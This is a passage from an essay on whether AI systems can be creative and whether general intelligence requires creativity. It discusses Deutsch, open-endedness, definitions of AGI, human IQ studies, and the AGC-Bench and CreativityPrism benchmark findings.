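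The intention might also belong to the people who write the programs and prompts. Pearson and colleagues answer that these people cannot foresee the result, much as Turing answered Lovelace. This is only partly right about mathematics. Whoever wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluator for the kissing number problem intended to find an arrangement with more spheres, but could not foresee what it would be. Because people set the goal and the machine found the solution, there is reason to divide the credit.

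Pearson and colleagues propose that creativity is an ability, so calling something creative means inferring that it can produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. A stated intention is good evidence of this ability, but so is a record of success. A monkey that types one good poem does not qualify, and neither does a machine that paints the same fine picture every time. AlphaEvolve does well by this standard because it improved on known results in several areas with the same method. The missing failure rates also matter under this standard, since one impressive proof could reflect either a real ability or a lucky run among thousands.

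Zeng (2026) argues in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* that a creative machine must find out for itself what is wrong in a situation, act, observe the consequences and then redefine the problem. This condition does not involve consciousness. AlphaEvolve observes the consequences of its changes through the scores and builds on them, but a person defines the problem, which stays the same throughout.

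*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) accepts that agents' products can be creative, but argues that the agents themselves have no interest of their own in a task, do not learn lastingly from experience, and do not act on intentions. It also argues that language models cannot reach transformational creativity, because they are models of existing human language and so share its limits. Franceschelli and Musolesi wrote this in April 2026, shortly before the unit distance disproof, which weakens their reasoning because it shows that ordinary mathematical language can express a proof no person has thought of. The disproof does not refute their conclusion, because it changes what mathematicians believe without necessarily changing the rules by which they work. Their own examples of transformational creativity include inventing a new kind of geometry.

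A machine can be creative without choosing its own problems. If a mathematician had disproved Erdős's conjecture, they would not have chosen the problem either, and nobody would have denied that the work was creative. Choosing problems is better understood as a further kind of creativity, and there the evidence favors people. When agents and people in the continual learning comparison asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or a test that others in the field could use.

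## Whether general intelligence requires creativity

Most people never disprove a famous conjecture, and nobody doubts their general intelligence because of that. A machine could therefore be generally intelligent without making historic discoveries. Whether it needs some humbler form of creativity is less clear, partly because people who say it does can mean different things:

- Creativity is part of what "general intelligence" means, so a machine without it does not qualify, however well it does everything else.
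- Creativity is a separate ability, which a general system needs in addition to reasoning, memory and the rest.
- Creativity comes along once other abilities are strong enough, so a general system will have it without anyone adding it.

If creativity is a separate ability, some systems should be weak at creative work but strong at everything else, whereas if it comes along with other abilities, creative scores should rise and fall with general ability. No experiment can refute the claim that creativity is part of what "general intelligence" means, though some definitions of the term are more useful than others.

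### Creativity as part of the meaning

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, gave the best-known argument that creativity defines general intelligence. It comes from "Creative Blocks", an essay in the magazine *Aeon*, of which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published an abridged version. Deutsch wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with general intelligence, and reasoned as follows:

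1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process in as much detail as one likes. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does.
2. People differ from everything else we know in their ability to create new explanations, such as why apples fall. Apes can copy useful behavior, but without understanding what it is for.
3. A program that lacks any mental ability characteristic of people is not an AGI, by definition.
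4. An AGI must therefore be able to create new explanations.

Deutsch called creativity "the defining attribute of an intelligent being". He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses, not by extracting them from observations. Deutsch concluded that a program whose thinking can never break fixed constraints would lack creativity. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argued that creative machines should be free to make conjectures, which several other contributors to the book containing that essay would consider dangerous.

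Deutsch also argued that programmers cannot get new explanations by the usual method of specifying the output they want. For example, if they want an explanation of dark matter and give the program a list of acceptable ones, none of those will be new, because the programmers have already thought of them.

Readers debated whether general intelligence requires creativity in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion. One argued that a program could generate hypotheses at random and test each against the data, since "Creativity is just search". Another replied that this was correct but no more helpful than saying that dark matter is just physics. Ashby had made much the same point at Dartmouth, that the difficulty lies in selection.

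Deutsch's argument about specifications fails wherever a program can check an answer that was not written into it. The evaluator that AlphaEvolve used for the kissing number problem tested whether spheres overlapped, and it did not contain the arrangement of 593 spheres that AlphaEvolve found. Deutsch's argument holds up better for explanations, because many hypotheses can fit the same data and nobody knows how to write a program that tests which one explains the data best.

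The essay's claim that AGI research had made no progress in six decades has held up poorly, given the mathematical discoveries of 2026. Some of these discoveries may still fall short of what Deutsch wanted, since a machine-checked proof that nobody understands explains little. Deutsch has since described a different condition. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he responded to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed for a future model by saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". A machine that explained dark matter because someone asked it to would meet the essay's condition but perhaps not this one.

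A more modest argument does not depend on Popper. General intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks. When no known method fits, coping means producing something that is new to the maker and works, which is what the standard definition of creativity requires. A traveler whose suitcase breaks open for the first time, and who ties it shut with shoelaces, has been creative in this sense. The argument makes some creativity part of general intelligence almost by definition, but only the everyday kind. It doesn't cover tasks that a known method can solve, such as dividing two numbers one has never divided before, and it doesn't require ideas that are new to history.

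### Open-endedness as a separate requirement

The best argument that creativity is an additional requirement concerns machines that surpass people. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a system must be open-ended to be superhuman across a wide range of tasks. An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.

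They make this precise by imagining an observer who watches a series of products, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting product *T* after seeing the first *t* products.

- The series is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later product *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). However many products the observer has seen, harder ones are always on the way.
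- The series is learnable if ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. Seeing more of the series always makes a given later product easier to predict.

In the simplest series that meets both conditions, the error equals the number of steps ahead, *T* − *t*. After 10 products, the error is 10 for the 20th product and 20 for the 30th, so the series is novel. After 15 products, the error for the 20th falls to 5, so the series is also learnable.

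Randomness alone does not meet the definition given by Hughes and colleagues. A television that shows pure noise offers nothing new once the observer knows the probabilities. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new kinds of noise is always novel, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something meets the definition also depends on the observer. An engineering student could learn from the aircraft designs, but a mouse couldn't understand them and a superintelligent alien would find nothing new in them. Schmidhuber's measure of interest also rules out pure randomness and depends on the observer, and Hughes and colleagues give a second version of their definition in terms of compression.

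AlphaGo was open-ended by this definition, but only at Go. AdA, an agent that learned from 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated world, kept showing new skills for about a month of training before the novelty leveled off. Language models trained on a fixed collection of text are not open-ended for an observer who has learned the patterns in that text.

Hughes and colleagues argue that people have accumulated knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes people at a wide range of tasks would have to outdo them at this too. They doubt that larger collections of text alone will produce this ability, because writers seldom record how an invention came about and an inventor has to keep adjusting to what they have already produced. They therefore treat open-endedness as something engineers must add.

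This argument is reasonable for superhuman machines, but it does not carry over to machines at the human level, because an individual person is not endlessly open-ended. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles, who eventually forgets the earlier ones that the later ones depend on. They think technology stays open-ended for people because societies compress knowledge into a form that their collective memory can hold. Endless invention is therefore something civilizations do, and too much to demand of a machine that only has to match one educated adult. Such a machine might instead need open-endedness that lasts for a certain time, which Hughes and colleagues also define.

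Their definition also lets the observer judge quality by deciding which features are worth predicting. They acknowledge that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. The 2026 proofs show that language models can make discoveries, but no finite number of discoveries can show that a system will keep making them.

### Creativity as a by-product

Newell, Shaw and Simon's theory that creative thinking is a special kind of problem solving suggests that a machine with general problem-solving ability would also be creative. Boden similarly thought that human creativity is an aspect of ordinary intelligence, not a special faculty of a gifted few, and that it draws on everyday abilities such as remembering, noticing analogies and criticizing one's own work. On this view, a great composer has more knowledge and persistence than someone who makes up a tune in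 the shower, but no extra mental component. If she was right, a machine with all the everyday abilities at the human level would be about as creative as people.

AlphaEvolve fits this view, since none of its parts is specifically for creativity. But a system can have every ability on the list without using them together. Language models, for example, tend to repeat themselves unless someone shows them their earlier answers. If combining the abilities is a separate skill, then creativity requires that skill as well as the abilities on the list.

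### Where definitions of general intelligence put ideas

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer can simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here *V* is the agent's expected success in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments get more weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about 1/1,000, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000.

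Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for producing ideas, so creativity counts only to the extent that it helps an agent succeed. It could still matter a lot, because simple rules can pose hard problems. The rules of Go are short, and AlphaGo won partly with moves that experts did not expect. The formula cannot serve as a practical test, however, because nobody can exactly calculate *K*, its measure of an environment's complexity.

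In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for comparing AI systems with skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as half of them, an "expert" system as well as 90% and a "virtuoso" system as well as 99%. They rate breadth separately, and class AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso system. They did not build a test, but they listed creativity among the things that a test of general intelligence should measure, alongside reasoning, social skills and learning new skills.

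*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and specified the tasks. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score gives 10 points to each of ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's scores on many tests correlate.

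Creativity is not one of the ten areas. Producing ideas falls under retrieving long-term memories, where "retrieval fluency" is worth 6 points out of 100. One of its sample tasks is to list as many uses of a pencil as possible, which is Guilford's unusual-uses test. Others are to list ways to get a reluctant child to school, list English palindromes or name pictured objects. Naming objects takes no originality, so producing ideas accounts for fewer than 6 points. Fluency is also scored on how quickly and easily ideas come, not on how unusual or good they are.

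A system that scored zero for fluency could still reach 94 points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects more generally that, with a simple average, strength in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Nine areas at 100% and one at 0% average 90%, whereas multiplying the ten scores together would give zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the scores for each area.

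GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received 4 of the 6 points for fluency, although their total scores were 27% and 57%. A six-point scale is too coarse to show a modest improvement in fluency. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave original research out of their definition of general intelligence. They separately define "Recursive AI" as an AI that could carry out all of AI research without people.

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, described in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), also has ten parts: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It defines generation as producing outputs such as text, speech and actions. A system could do that well without producing anything new, so new ideas would fit more naturally under problem solving. The plan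 is to give people and AI systems the same tasks and see where each system falls in the range of human results.

Of these four definitions, only Morris and colleagues' mentions creativity, and it includes no tasks. The people who designed the scores seem to have expected creativity to show up in other abilities, or to have thought that an educated adult doesn't need much of it.

### Intelligence and divergent thinking in people

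Psychologists have compared people's scores on intelligence and divergent thinking tests since Guilford's time. In 2021 Anne Gerwig and colleagues combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with about 34,600 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.25. If both abilities follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average intelligence also have above-average divergent thinking, against 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 when researchers scored answers for originality, gave the task under test conditions and told people to be creative.

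Some psychologists believe that intelligence helps creativity only up to a threshold, traditionally an IQ of 120, beyond which a higher IQ adds nothing. Kyung Hee Kim's 2005 meta-analysis found no support for such a threshold. In 2013 Emanuel Jauk and colleagues used data from 297 people to look for the threshold instead of assuming it was 120. They found it at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas, about 100 for having at least two original ideas and about 120 for having many original ideas. They found no threshold for creative achievement in life, where higher intelligence kept helping.

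Jauk's results suggest that the IQ threshold depends on how demanding the measure of creativity is. Almost anyone can list several uses for a brick, so above a modest IQ, the number people list depends on something other than intelligence. On a harder measure, intelligence continues to make a difference up to a higher IQ. That would explain why earlier studies, which used different measures, disagreed.

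The threshold dispute is about whether creativity requires intelligence. The correlation of 0.25 is more relevant to whether intelligence requires creativity, because it means that many highly intelligent people score poorly on divergent thinking. Intelligence in people therefore does not require strong divergent thinking. But even a low scorer can list a few uses for a brick, so the studies cannot show what general intelligence would be like in someone with no creativity at all.

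### One factor across 67 benchmarks

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues ran the largest test of these questions on machines in *AGC-Bench*, published in July 2026. They screened 3,101 papers, found 497 creativity benchmarks and adopted 78. Their analysis uses the 67 that need little more than text, grouped into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and mathematics, stories, figurative language, and humor. They ran 83 models from 2024 to 2026 on up to 50 items from each benchmark. To combine different scales, they converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average model. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, though not in every domain.

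They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why several scores rise and fall together. Suppose children take tests of vocabulary, spelling, sprinting and jumping. If vocabulary scores rise with spelling scores, and sprinting with jumping, but the two pairs are unrelated, two factors explain the pattern, one verbal and one athletic. If all four scores rise together, one factor is enough. The calculation shows how many factors there are, and the researcher has to work out what they represent.

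In AGC-Bench, one factor was enough, accounting for 81.5% of the variation across the six domains. After standardization, each domain contributes one unit of variation, and the main factor accounted for 4.89 of the six units. Unrelated domains would have given a factor of little more than one unit. When the researchers analyzed 1,000 tables of random numbers, the largest factor exceeded 1.53 units in only 5% of them. If every pair of domains had the same correlation *r*, the main factor would account for 1 + 5*r* units, so 4.89 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78 between domains.

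Beaty and colleagues call the factor *C*, by analogy with *g*, the general factor in human intelligence tests. They argue that it is related to intelligence but separate from it. The overall AGC-Bench score correlated at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, the exam that Schapiro and colleagues also used, and at 0.55 with a reasoning test made up of letter-string puzzles like Copycat's, with shuffled alphabets so that models cannot rely on memorized answers. When the researchers removed the part of each domain score that the puzzle scores predict, one factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variation.

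### What the factor might be

General ability could produce the same factor. If the children in the example ranged in age from 5 to 15, the older ones would do better at everything, so all four scores would rise together and the hidden quantity would be age. The 83 models also differ widely in size and release date. Among the 42 open models with published sizes, the AGC-Bench score correlated at 0.69 with the total number of parameters. The correlation fell to 0.37 when the researchers counted only the parameters active at one time, so size is an incomplete explanation.

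Controlling for a single reasoning test does not fully control for general ability. The puzzles' correlation of 0.55 with the AGC-Bench score means that they account for only about 30% (0.55²) of its variation. A broader measure of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, correlated with AGC-Bench at 0.77 and so accounts for about 59%. The analysis that controlled only for the puzzles is therefore a weak test of whether the factor is separate from general ability.

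Three language models scored the 23 more subjective benchmarks, and a shared taste among them could have made the domains look alike. But one factor still explained 73.6% of the variation on the 40 benchmarks scored by formula, compared with 85.5% on the 23 scored by the models. Any shared taste may therefore have strengthened the factor but did not create it.

Many of the formulas also measure correctness or overlap with a reference answer, which rewards a model for producing what somebody has already written. A model that follows instructions carefully and writes clear English would do well on these measures in all six domains. The common factor could therefore be largely this kind of competence, which is part of quality rather than novelty. Beaty and colleagues also say that their benchmark does not test transformational creativity, the kind that might depend least on competence.

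They offer two experiments as evidence that they are measuring creativity. Both used five tasks that people had also done: alternate uses, scientific ideas, design problems, metaphors and short stories. Telling 18 models to "be creative" rather than "be effective" raised scores by 1.40 standard units. Switching on the reasoning mode in ten models raised scores by 0.34 units.

The researchers divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across models, so these figures show how consistent a change was. An average rise of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.50 gives 1.40, but so does a rise of 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The experiments therefore do not show that the instruction had four times as large an effect as reasoning, and they involved different models. The scores measured novelty and diversity, and assessed quality only by checking that each answer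 was valid. Since a model told to be creative will naturally give more unusual answers, the result shows that models can follow the instruction, but not that their ideas improved.

Another comparison in the paper weakens the claim of a single general creativity. The researchers ranked 80 models by AGC-Bench and by the five tasks, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.56. AGC-Bench thus predicted another measure of creativity about as well as it predicted the letter-string puzzles. Between the two rankings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th place to last, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose from 69th to third.

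On the same five tasks, the best person scored 0.65 and the best model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53. With 201 people and 80 models, a person would finish first about 72% of the time even if the two groups were equally good, so the lead is weak evidence that people are better. The result also depends on the scoring. When the researchers rated the answers with AGC-Judge, a model they had trained to imitate other model judges, models averaged 33.5 out of 50 and people 22.1. A prompt that warned the judge about its bias toward AI text reduced the gap from 11.4 points to 7.4.

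People's scores varied more from task to task than models' did. On a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, models scored 0.64 and people 0.42. A person may write good metaphors but poor design proposals, because people spend years on some things and neglect others. Language models learn from the same wide range of text, so a better-trained model tends to improve at everything. That makes the by-product claim more plausible for language models than for people.

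### Eight tasks that disagree

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityPrism*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether creativity is one ability. They tested 17 models on eight tasks (nine in a 2025 version) in divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning, and sorted 17 measures into quality, novelty and diversity. Measures from the same task or domain usually correlated well, but correlations between domains were weaker. The novelty measures correlated least with one another, and two had a correlation of −0.25.

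The table gives averages calculated from their results. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| | Ten smaller open models | Seven large models |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Divergent thinking | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Quality | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Novelty | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Diversity | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The large models were far ahead in reasoning and writing but only slightly ahead in divergent thinking. Hou and colleagues suggest that companies train their models for reasoning and writing but put no special emphasis on divergent thinking. If they are right, part of creativity improves only when models are trained for it, not as a result of general ability.

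The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Beaty and colleagues averaged about 11 benchmarks in each domain before comparing domains, whereas Hou and colleagues compared single measures. Averaging hides disagreement. Suppose every pair of tasks, in the same domain or in different ones, has a correlation of only 0.3. The average of ten tasks in one domain then correlates with the average of ten tasks in another at

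0.3 / ((1 + 9 × 0.3)/10) = 0.3/0.37 = 0.81

This is close to the 0.78 implied by AGC-Bench. Individual creative tasks can therefore have little in common even though averages over many of them rise together. A developer can use the average to tell which of two models is more creative overall, but someone who needs a model for one kind of work should test it on that work.

The CreativityPrism correlations are also less certain. With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be confidently distinguished from chance, so some of the weak correlations may be stronger than measured and others may be due to chance. CreativityPrism tested fewer and older models than AGC-Bench and did not include scientific discovery.

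Because the novelty measures disagree, these results cannot show whether creativity is a separate ability that a general system would need. In the table, the large models lead by 0.25 in quality and 0.15 in novelty, so general ability seems to improve quality more reliably than novelty. But Hou and colleagues point out that novelty is always judged against something, and that their tasks use different comparisons. One counts word sequences that do not occur in existing text, another looks for solutions to a programming problem that people had not used, and a third rates how unusual a use for an object is. A model can do well by one standard and badly by another for reasons unrelated to a general talent for novelty.
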